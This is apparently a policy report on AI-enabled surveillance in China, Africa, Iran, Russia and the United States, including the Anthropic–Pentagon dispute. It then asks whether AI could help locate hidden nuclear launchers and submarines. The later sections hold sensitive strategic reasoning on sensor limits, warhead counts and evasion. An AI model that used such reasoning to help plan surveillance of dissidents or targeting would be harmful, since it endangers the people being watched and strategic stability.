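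According to the averages in *AI-tocracy*, only a quarter of the unrest events were protests. About 30% were demands, such as calls for aid or a change of policy, and 45% were threats, for example to organise a boycott. The street-view researchers had many times more protests to study, so their data on protest is probably better.

### Contracts and the systems behind them

Contracts may not accurately show how much AI the police use. Beraja and colleagues identified AI purchases mainly by the seller, and some sellers, such as Hikvision, also make hardware. A police station that ordered ordinary equipment from one of them could therefore count as a buyer of AI. The measure also doesn't account for contract size, so the system for 30 million people counts the same as a small one.

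The main analysis leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the security AI contracts in Xinjiang. It therefore understates surveillance in the region that probably has the most. Equipment that a city has bought also may not work as planned. CSET's *Designing Alternatives to China’s Surveillance State* contrasts the existing system with the official vision of automatically updated files on citizens.

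If these errors are random, they make AI look less effective than it is, because some prefectures with little working AI are counted as having a lot. The errors would exaggerate AI's effect only if contract numbers also reflected something else that reduces unrest, such as a well-funded police force.

The technology has also changed since the contracts in *AI-tocracy* ended in 2019, before language models could read a population's messages. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes documents about Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that is developing AI to estimate people's "political risk" from their internet activity, location and phone records before they do anything in public. The success of face recognition is weak evidence that such predictions are accurate. But language models can also search private messages, which street cameras cannot, so the older results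 could underestimate how much today's systems reduce protest.

### Protest as a measure of opposition

Protests have become more common in China even as surveillance has spread. Tibetan Review's *Far more protests taking place in China than reported* (2026) cites figures from Sky News and the China Dissent Monitor, which recorded more than 5,000 protests in 2025. The number for the first eleven months was 48% higher than a year earlier. Kevin Slaten, the project's research lead, says the true number is much higher but doesn't know by how much. Freedom House reports that small-business owners protested more in the first half of 2026 than in any other period since 2022.

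The increase does not prove that surveillance fails, because the economy has slowed and the increase might have been larger without AI. Researchers could test this by comparing prefectures that suffered similar economic losses but had different amounts of AI, much as Beraja and colleagues did with weather.

Whether surveillance deters protesters also depends on why they protest. Economic grievances account for 85% of the cases the monitor has recorded since June 2022. Workers who demand unpaid wages usually want officials to know who they are and what their employer owes them, so face recognition gives them little reason to stay home. Many are also careful not to blame the central government.

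Some protests grow too quickly for the police to find an organiser in advance. In the summer of 2025, a protest over school bullying in the city of Jiangyou became a protest against the authorities. Hundreds of people joined, and some called for democracy before it ended in violent clashes with police.

A fall in protests would not prove that people had become more content. Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens* (2026) names "lying flat", which means refusing to compete and doing only the minimum, as another way people express discontent. Protest databases do not record a young graduate who gives up on a career for this reason, and face recognition does not help the police suppress this kind of discontent.

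## AI surveillance in other autocracies and in democracies

China took decades to build its surveillance system, and it employs huge numbers of people to act on what the cameras and computers find. A smaller government can now buy cameras, face-recognition software and a control room from a foreign company, often with a loan. These sales spread the ability to watch people, but a government can use the equipment to repress them only if it also has obedient police and usable records, and no court or parliament stops it.

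### Buying a surveillance system

In March 2026, Britain's Institute of Development Studies (IDS) and the African Digital Rights Network published *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, a study of 11 countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Zimbabwe. The 11 governments have spent at least $2 billion on AI-enabled cameras and their control centres, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). Bencherif's *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* puts Nigeria's spending alone at more than $470 million. The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries.

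The true total must be higher because, as Inter Press Service notes, the researchers found no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine. African governments have also bought surveillance technology from companies outside China. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023) describes an earlier study of five African governments, whose suppliers included American, British, European and Israeli companies.

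Chinese surveillance systems sell in Africa partly because they are available and affordable, and partly because buyers hope they will make up for poor infrastructure and help with local security threats, according to DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023). Unrest seems to be another reason. In a separate study of trade in face-recognition AI, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no such bias in imports from the United States. The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the decline may have come first, since a government that is already becoming more authoritarian would want the technology anyway.

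Whether a government owns AI surveillance technology is a poor predictor of how it behaves. In 2019, Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries, including 51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies.

Spending is also a poor guide to what the systems can do. A typical African purchase is 2,000 to 5,000 smart cameras, according to ADF Magazine. In a city of five million people, 5,000 cameras would be one for every thousand residents, whereas Weber counts one for every two people in China. And the software can identify a person only if a database already contains their face and name.

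Bencherif writes that the IDS researchers found little sign that the cameras reduce crime, and that many of them are in neighbourhoods where opposition parties organise. The locations are evidence that governments want to monitor the opposition, but they don't show how well the cameras serve that purpose. Still, a few thousand cameras can be useful after a protest, when the police already know the place and time and only need to identify the people who were there. Ugandan police said they had used Huawei cameras to track down some of the more than 800 people they arrested after protests in November 2020.

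### Cameras and mass killing in Iran

Iran's government has tried to replace street patrols with cameras. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in September 2022, Iranians protested for months and many women stopped covering their hair. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify unveiled women and warn them by text message. Text messages don't attract the attention of bystanders, who can film an officer dragging a woman into a van.

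By mid-June the police said they had sent almost a million warnings to women seen unveiled in cars, impounded about 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. That is roughly one impounded car for every 500 warnings. The warnings took little work because a computer can look up a licence plate, but people had to seize the cars and hear the cases.

Many women continued to defy the rule. In December 2024 the government suspended a harsher dress law before it took effect, and by 2025 unveiled women were a common sight in Tehran. Enforcement failed because there were too many offenders to punish. The calibration dilemma does not explain the failure, because anyone can see whether a woman is wearing a headscarf.

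Protests over the collapse of the currency began in Tehran in late December 2025 and grew into a nationwide uprising. On 8 January the authorities cut off the internet, and security forces killed thousands of people over the next few days. The government put the death toll above 3,000, and human rights groups counted more. The shutdown must also have deprived the state of much of the data its surveillance relies on.

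Iran's regime survived because enough of its men were willing to shoot. Cameras may have helped the police find participants afterwards, but they didn't prevent the uprising or end it. Iran's system is much less advanced than China's, but even if it had identified everyone in the crowds, the government would still have had to either make concessions or use force against crowds that size.

### Face recognition in Moscow

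Russia has used face recognition against much smaller acts of protest. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, identified him, and stopped him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record it. The court accepted that they had used it, since the government did not deny it and nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly. It found no pressing need to use such intrusive technology against a peaceful man who had endangered nobody.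 The ruling offers Russians little protection, because Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

Before face recognition, the police could seldom punish a lone protester unless an officer saw him, but now a photograph taken by a stranger may be enough. Russia's cameras are therefore probably more useful for deterring individuals and small groups than Iran's were against a mass movement.

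### Critics who have left the country

Some governments also pursue their critics abroad. Freedom House recorded 1,219 physical incidents committed by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024, including assassinations, abductions and unlawful deportations. Such operations require agents abroad and can cause a diplomatic crisis. Watching exiles online and threatening their relatives at home is much cheaper.

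To do this, a security service has to find the critical posts, identify the writers, look up their families, and send an officer to visit them. Language models mainly reduce the cost of the first two steps. They can read posts in any major language, and Lermen's experiments suggest they can often identify a pseudonymous writer for a few dollars. The visit still takes an officer's time, but it happens in the home country, where foreign police cannot interfere.

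AI companies will find it hard to prevent this. Lermen and colleagues point out that their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, none of which looks harmful by itself. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring protests in Western countries, apparently for Chinese security services. The tool seems to have run on other companies' models, so the ban probably did not disable it.

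### What American agencies can buy

American agencies face courts and elections, but they can obtain a great deal of data without asking a judge. Phone apps collect location data, often for advertising, and data brokers buy and resell it. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how the government came to buy this data too. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of someone's location history. The Court extended this principle to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Agencies maintain that the warrant requirement doesn't apply to data they buy.

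The purchases appear to be very large. The military's Special Operations Command reportedly bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and several branches of the military bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Washington Times (2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told senators in March that the bureau's own purchases of location data had produced "valuable intelligence". Senator Ron Wyden called them a violation of the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, while Senator Tom Cotton defended them. Supporters can reply that any company could buy the same data, but the government, unlike a company, has the power to arrest people.

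### What Section 702 allows

Agencies can also read the contents of some Americans' messages without a warrant. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets them compel American communications companies to hand over the calls and messages of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures once a year but does not approve each target. In 2025 there were 349,823 targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message, and the FBI can later search the stored messages for the American's name.

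The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court reportedly approved a year of collection in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval expires on 17 March 2027. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, supported by evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

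The government wants Congress to restore the law, and some members want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not decided by 18 November. More than 25 advocacy groups oppose adding it to the bill and want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they argue that reform is more urgent because AI is making it cheaper to analyse large amounts of Americans' data.

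### What language models add to stored data

Before language models, intelligence agencies combined datasets mostly by matching names or phone numbers. Models that can identify anonymous writers and search text by meaning let an analyst look for people who hold a particular opinion, instead of starting with a suspect. Just Security's examples include asking who holds "unAmerican" views or is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally.

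A second article, Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, explains how this could weaken the rules that protect Americans whose messages the agencies collect.

| Rule | How it works | How a language model could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Agencies delete most information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official approves keeping it | The model can write reasons to keep messages faster than an official can check them |
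| Masking | Reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and analysts must ask for the name | The model can infer the name from other details |
| Search logs | Typing an American's name or email address leaves a record | The model can find the person from a general question, so nobody types the name |

These arguments are about what models could do. The government has not disclosed enough about its use of models to show how often this happens.

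Search logs can also be incomplete when surveillance doesn't use AI. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Patel says that over 99% of the searches follow the rules. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes an unpublished ruling, known from press reports, in which a court criticised the government for using filters to pick out Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If so, the official figures are incomplete. Similarly, Glukhin had no document to prove his case because Russia did not record its uses of face recognition.

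### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 a public dispute arose over the use of AI on such data. Anthropic's Claude was already running on the military's classified networks, under a contract that ruled out its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked the company to drop both restrictions and allow any lawful use.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refuses to allow the company's AI to be used for mass domestic surveillance, which he calls incompatible with democratic values (Amodei, 2026). He supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He argues that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI, which can combine purchased records into a detailed picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

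The Pentagon considered the restriction unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and would not let any company dictate its operational decisions (Ford 2026, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* that Anthropic had offered exceptions for particular military scenarios, but that he could not predict everything the Pentagon might need AI for over the next 20 years. He also complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its system.

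This last complaint is probably closest to the real disagreement. If analysing purchased records does not count as surveillance, the Pentagon can reject mass surveillance and still want Claude to analyse the movements of millions of Americans. People briefed on the talks said Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified FISA material, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use it on unclassified commercial data.

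A democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can replace a government but not the head of an AI company, so Congress and the courts should set the limits. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but he objected to its threats to blacklist Anthropic or force it to remove the restrictions.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In August a California judge struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The second law defines the risk more broadly and does not require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear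 the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Both cases are about the designations, so they are unlikely to settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data.

A supplier's refusal is weak protection. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, for lawful operational use of their AI. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but what that ban covers depends on the same disputed definition. The Pentagon could also run an open-weight model without a supplier's consent.

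### Warrants and the security case

Bankston and Soltani proposed their tenfold cost test because high costs had protected privacy where the law did not. According to Just Security, a US Army programme during the Vietnam War used some 1,500 agents to watch civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and others, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At the November 2026 price of a small model, reading 5,000 tokens a day from each of 100,000 people would cost $50 a day in total, though infiltrating their meetings would still take agents.

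A warrant requirement restores some of the lost protection. An officer has to set out the evidence about one person, and a judge has to read it, so the work grows with the number of people searched. Internal paperwork no longer limits searches in this way if a model can write it. Agencies can also buy certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House passed in 2024, would have stopped these purchases, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar legislation is pending. Advocacy groups also want a warrant requirement for Section 702 searches, but it would protect only Americans, not foreigners who use American email services.

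Opponents of further restrictions argue on security grounds that investigators need to move quickly. The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. Baker (2026) notes in *Answers to Written Questions from Members of the Senate Judiciary Committee* that targets such as Hezbollah and the Chinese security services use American communications systems. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told CNN (2026) that he feared recent limits on searches might cause officials to miss a hint about a terrorist's plans. An investigator who finds an American's phone number in a terrorist's messages may not yet have enough evidence for a warrant, and the American may even be the intended victim.

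The 60% figure shows that the collection is valuable, but the warrant proposal would restrict only searches of the collected data for Americans. The FBI recorded about 20 such searches a day in 2025, and courts could probably handle that many warrant requests. A better objection is that investigators may lack the evidence for a warrant early in a case, although exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent would partly address this.

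Base rates also affect how many false alarms a search produces. Someone in regular contact with a known terrorist is much more likely to be involved in a plot than a random citizen, so searches that start from a known target should produce fewer false alarms. This makes the security case much stronger for these searches than for using AI to screen purchased data on everybody. Just Security adds that analysts may follow up weak alarms because they fear more blame for missing a real threat than for pursuing a false one.

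AI could also help with oversight. An inspector could have a model check the stated reason for every search at almost no cost and pass doubtful searches to a person. This would work only if agencies also had to log searches that a model carries out by itself.

### Does AI favour autocracies?

Bencherif cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that even the KGB lacked the staff to read reports on every Soviet citizen. If a shortage of staff was the main limit on dictators, while laws already limited democracies, cheaper surveillance should help dictators more.

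In June 2026 six researchers replied to this view in an essay for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). They argue that AI has not given established autocracies total control, and that people who know the state watches and censors them may trust it less. They see the greater danger in countries that are becoming autocratic. These governments could never have built China's network of informers and local officials, but they can buy parts of its technology ready-made. The essay lists Sri Lanka, the Philippines, Indonesia and Myanmar's military junta among the interested governments.

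For established autocracies, the essay relies mainly on China's rising protests, which are weak evidence by themselves. The claim about new autocracies is more convincing, and it fits the finding that weak democracies buy Chinese face recognition in years of unrest. But buying a ready-made system does not give such a government grid workers who know every household, or soldiers who will fire on a crowd. The system should help most against journalists, opposition candidates and protest organisers, whom a modest police force can arrest once it knows where they are.

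According to the PRIO essay, a face-recognition network is hard to remove once a government has connected it to the national identity database, even if that government later loses power. A country that acquires the system to catch car thieves may therefore still have it when a newly elected government wants to find its critics.

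## Whether AI can find hidden nuclear forces

To destroy a hidden nuclear weapon, an attacker has to complete five steps:

1. **Detect** something that might be a weapon, such as a bright spot in a radar image or a faint hum in the ocean.
2. **Identify** it as a missile launcher or submarine, and not an ordinary truck, a decoy or a whale.
3. **Track** it until the moment of attack.
4. **Strike** before it has moved out of reach of the explosion.
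5. **Confirm** that it is gone, or attack again.

AI helps mainly with detection, identification and tracking, because these depend on interpreting data. A program can go through radar images and underwater recordings faster than any team of analysts, and it can combine signals that are too weak to mean much separately. AI helps less with the strike itself, because a missile's flight time depends on distance and speed. It is also hard for AI to improve confirmation that the strike destroyed its target. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale, notes that American GPS satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. However, detecting an explosion does not show whether a launcher was underneath it.

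An attacker must succeed at all five steps to destroy a weapon, so the probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the attacker destroys a given weapon only 77% of the time. Perfect detection would raise this to 81%. To destroy the weapon 95% of the time, the attacker would need each step to succeed about 99% of the time.

### Searching for launchers on the road

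Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, according to Pimpale, so a surprise attack could hit them without any search. Finding them becomes difficult once they disperse in a crisis.

Satellite cameras can show details smaller than a metre, but not at night or through cloud. Radar works in both, but its waves are centimetres long, so a sharp picture would normally require an antenna too large for a satellite. Synthetic aperture radar solves this by combining the echoes a satellite receives at many points along its path, as if one huge antenna had received them all. This works best for objects that stay still. To find a moving truck, the satellite can instead look for echoes whose frequency has shifted, much as the pitch of a siren changes when an ambulance drives past.

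The usefulness of these satellites depends on the revisit time, the interval between two passes over the same place. During the Gulf War, when the US-led coalition was hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, the United States had only one known radar satellite of this kind. It passed over the Middle East every few days, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Pimpale puts today's interval at about 30 minutes. The United States plans to launch in 2028 the first satellite of a new constellation for tracking moving vehicles. Unless coverage is continuous, a launcher's crew can drive from one shelter to the next while no satellite is overhead.

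Image-recognition software then has to pick out the launchers. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training the software.

Launchers are rare among trucks, however, so base rates are as much of a problem here as in a search for dissidents. If 100 launchers were driving among a million trucks, software that recognised 99% of launchers and mistook one truck in a thousand for a launcher would flag about 1,100 vehicles. The attacker would need at least one warhead for each vehicle and would still miss one launcher. A second sensor could rule out many of the trucks, but a good decoy might fool both sensors.

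Drones could take a closer look, but each can observe only what is in its line of sight, most fly slower than sound, and Russian and Chinese air defences could shoot many of them down. Pimpale also considers ground sensors disguised as rocks. If soldiers found one, they would probably search the whole route for others.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated how a launcher could escape a planned American constellation of 21 radar satellites. The United States later cancelled the programme, but the geometry still applies:

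- **Obstacles.** Trees on both sides of a road hide a launcher almost completely. Three-storey buildings or steep hills leave the radar with roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting it.
- **Turns.** The radar detects motion only towards or away from the satellite. A launcher moving at 20 km/h across the line of sight disappears for 36 to 100 seconds, during which it can travel 200 to 560 metres. If it turns at a busy junction, the radar operator may not know which vehicle to follow afterwards.
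- **Flat panels.** A box with smooth metal sides reflects most of the beam away from the satellite. If this reduced the launcher's radar signature from 10 square metres to 0.2, the constellation would need 200 satellites instead of 21.

Li considered so many satellites too costly. That judgement is less convincing now that companies operate constellations of thousands, although a radar satellite needs much more power than one that relays internet traffic. American forces also have mobile missile launchers to protect. Wermeling (2026), in *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, treats it as an open question whether those of new US Army and Marine units could survive Chinese surveillance.

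### How far a launcher can drive in 30 minutes

A land-based missile takes up to about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a launcher moving at 60 km/h can travel 30 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres.

Li gives a 100-kiloton warhead a lethal radius of 2.875 kilometres against a typical mobile missile. One explosion therefore covers about 26 square kilometres. Circles have to overlap to leave no gaps, so Li counts only 2*r*² as useful coverage, or 16.5 square kilometres. If *R* is the distance the launcher can travel and *r* is the lethal radius:

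*warheads needed = πR² ÷ 2r²*

| Time since the attacker last knew the launcher's position | Possible area (km²) | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2,827 | 171 |
| 14 minutes | 616 | 37 |
| 5 minutes | 79 | 5 |
| 2 minutes | 13 | 1 |

Destroying 20 launchers would take about 3,400 warheads at 171 each, more than the 3,066 that Li counted on all American submarines and land-based missiles.

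The area grows with the square of the time, so halving the delay cuts the number of warheads to a quarter. Li assumes a 14-minute flight from 4,000 kilometres away, but an attacker could shorten the delay by firing from a submarine near the coast. The attacker could also send the missile an updated position during its flight. If the update arrived less than three minutes before impact, one warhead would be enough.

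Updating a warhead's target in flight would require a sensor that can locate the launcher at that moment and a radio link that works during a nuclear war. The warhead would also have to change course late in its flight, by up to 28 kilometres if the update came two minutes before impact. Most ballistic warheads cannot do this, because they coast along a path set by the rocket. AI could provide the update, but the attacker would need a different kind of missile to use it.

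The launchers in Li's analysis were slower than 60 km/h and often had to stay on winding roads. At 20 to 40 km/h, with 14 minutes to escape, destroying each one would take only 2 to 16 warheads. Li concluded that the United States could destroy all 20 mobile missiles he expected China to have if it knew their locations when it fired. Driving away would therefore not be enough to protect so small a force, and China would have to keep the launchers hidden before the attack.

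### Listening for submarines

Navies can search for submarines with passive or active sonar. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of machinery and propellers. It doesn't reveal the listener, but at first it gives only the submarine's direction, and the listener has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out a powerful pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. However, it reveals the ship that uses it, and submarines have coatings that absorb some of the sound.

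Pimpale estimates the range of low-frequency active sonar at 50 to 100 kilometres. At 100 kilometres, one ship covers about 31,000 square kilometres. Stefanick (2025) writes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres. Covering 30 million square kilometres at once would take more than 950 ships with a sonar range of 100 kilometres, or about 3,800 with a range of 50.

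The search is much easier where submarines have to use a narrow passage. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, Soviet submarines had to sail between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to bring their short-range missiles close to the United States. The US Navy placed a network of microphones, called SOSUS, on the seabed there. Layers of warm and dense water trap sound at certain depths and carry it for hundreds of miles, so the network could roughly locate a submarine. Aircraft and other submarines then searched that area.

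Longer-range missiles later allowed Soviet submarines to stay in "bastions", protected waters near their own coast that were too shallow for this effect. American submarines followed them there, helped by towed microphones and tapped undersea cables. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

This shows that much of a major power's submarine fleet can lose its concealment. But Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones, and submarines have since become so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew hears the other. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to follow them with. According to Stefanick, it had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

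Better software can recover some of the lost range. In the simplest case, sound spreads evenly and its intensity falls with the square of distance, so a program that can recognise a signal a quarter as strong doubles a microphone's range and quadruples the area it covers. But an opponent who makes submarines four times quieter cancels the gain. Stefanick also argues that signal processing cannot fully compensate for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean. Lowering the threshold to catch fainter sounds produces more false alarms, and changing conditions distort sound on its way to the microphone.

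In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI applied to passive sonar. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually, and considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. A forecast that long is uncertain because AI could also speed up research on the sensors.

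Sensors that don't use sound have their own physical limits:

- **Magnetism.** A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance. Doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Ordinary detectors work at a few hundred metres, and Pimpale reports a Chinese one from 2017 that could work at six kilometres.
- **Wakes.** A moving submarine disturbs the water above it, and radar satellites can sometimes detect the pattern on the surface. Submarines can reduce it by going deeper or slower.
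- **Lasers.** Light of certain colours can reach a submarine up to about 200 metres down and reflect back to a satellite. It can't pass through cloud or sea ice.
- **Neutrinos.** A submarine's reactor emits these particles, and no shielding stops them. But they are so hard to catch that one Japanese detector contains 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes for far smaller ones, which he admits is speculative.

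AI could combine several weak signals of this kind, and an attacker may be able to wait for clear weather. But the sensors have to detect something first, and wake detection and lasers may both miss a submarine that is deep, slow and under cloud.

A submarine's safety depends almost entirely on not being found, because destroying it is comparatively easy once the attacker knows where it is. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge has a lethal radius of 2.25 miles (3.6 kilometres). A submarine patrolling at 10 km/h could be anywhere in an area of 79 square kilometres 30 minutes after it is located. Three such charges would cover that area by Li's method. Destroying a launcher on a good road would take many times more weapons.

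An attacker could also follow a submarine from the moment it leaves port. Underwater drones would be cheaper for this than attack submarines, and AI could let them operate without constant radio contact. Powering them is a greater obstacle than controlling them, because batteries run down and diesel engines are noisy. The submarine can also lead its pursuer past friendly ships or microphones that might detect it.

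Stefanick argues that new sensors may help the defender first, because a navy can install and maintain them more easily near its own coast. This applies mainly to China and Russia, which keep their missile submarines close to home. Clark and Walton of the Hudson Institute report that both countries have placed fixed and mobile sensors in these waters, backed by aircraft, ships and mines.

### Why a 95% chance is not enough

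An attacker who can destroy each target with probability *p* has a much lower chance of destroying all of them. With *n* independent targets, that chance is *pⁿ*.

| Number of targets | 95% against each | 99% against each | 99.9% against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 89% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | Less than 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 targets would leave an average of 2.5 intact. A surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

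The calculation changes if failures are correlated. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the defender has a secret countermeasure that defeats the whole search, and that otherwise the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each target. The overall chance of destroying any one target is still 95%, but the chance of destroying all 50 rises from 8% to 58%. The chance that the whole arsenal survives also rises, from practically zero to 4%.

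Both sides can have such shared weaknesses. Software trained on parade photographs could miss every launcher if the army had changed the shape of all of them. A navy whose submarines all have the same noisy pump could lose its entire fleet if an enemy discovered how to detect that pump. Correlation can therefore make a disarming strike more likely to succeed while making it much harder for the attacker to know the odds.

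### The case that concealment is eroding

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They summarise their argument in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. States have protected their arsenals by hardening them, hiding them and building many weapons. More accurate missiles make hardening less effective, better sensors make hiding less effective, and arms reductions since the Cold War have left fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy.

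They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If failures were independent, two of the 2017 warheads would have a 99% chance and three would have a 99.9% chance. An attacker with 600 of them, three for each silo in a large field of 200, would then have an 82% chance of destroying every silo, provided that the missiles were still inside.

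This is good evidence that concrete silos protect missiles less than they used to, but silos were never hidden. On concealment, Lieber and Press mainly cite improvements in radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and data processing, and they accept that finding mobile forces is still a major challenge. They reasonably conclude that concealment "can no longer be assumed", but this is far from showing that an attacker could find all of a country's hidden forces.

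Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that a large lead in AI could change this by the mid-2030s. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the missile's owner has the advantage. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. The leading state could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could build weapons to evade them.

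Pimpale supports the tenfold saving with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. Even if AI eliminated all of these costs, spending would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Some of that fall is possible, because the price of components includes a lot of engineering and testing. A satellite navigation camera can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. Pimpale says his forecast does not require better robots, but a tenfold saving without them looks optimistic.

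Pimpale's argument could still hold with a smaller saving if the leading state also built its systems quickly. He estimates that fielding enough sensors to expose a rival's submarines could take that state two to four years, while a new submarine would take at least five to seven years even if AI did most of the design.

### Decoys, jamming and untested plans

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold in most circumstances, partly because hiding nuclear forces is often cheaper than finding them. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. An army can build fake launchers, drive the real ones faster, or cover roads with netting. In a crisis, a state could also jam radar satellites or shoot them down. Many of these methods work even if the defender's AI is worse than the attacker's.

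Pimpale describes how the contest over launchers might develop. The defender covers roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar the way a microwave oven's door keeps the waves inside. The attacker turns to cameras, which can see through the mesh, so the defender adds cloth. The attacker then uses lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking through the cloth, and the defender seals the tunnel or switches to electric launchers. Pimpale thinks the defender could put up the mesh within months, but points out that the later steps turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive network of fixed shelters.

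That network could still protect the missiles if the attacker didn't know which part of it they were in. At the earlier figure of 5.75 kilometres of road per warhead (twice the lethal radius), destroying 500 kilometres of covered road would take 87 warheads. A large arsenal would have enough warheads for one such network, but not for dozens.

AI can also improve deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" instead of giving armies perfect knowledge. A defender could, for example, use AI to plan decoy movements that look like those of real launchers. The attacker would need examples of successful deception to train its own software, but it would not know when it had been deceived.

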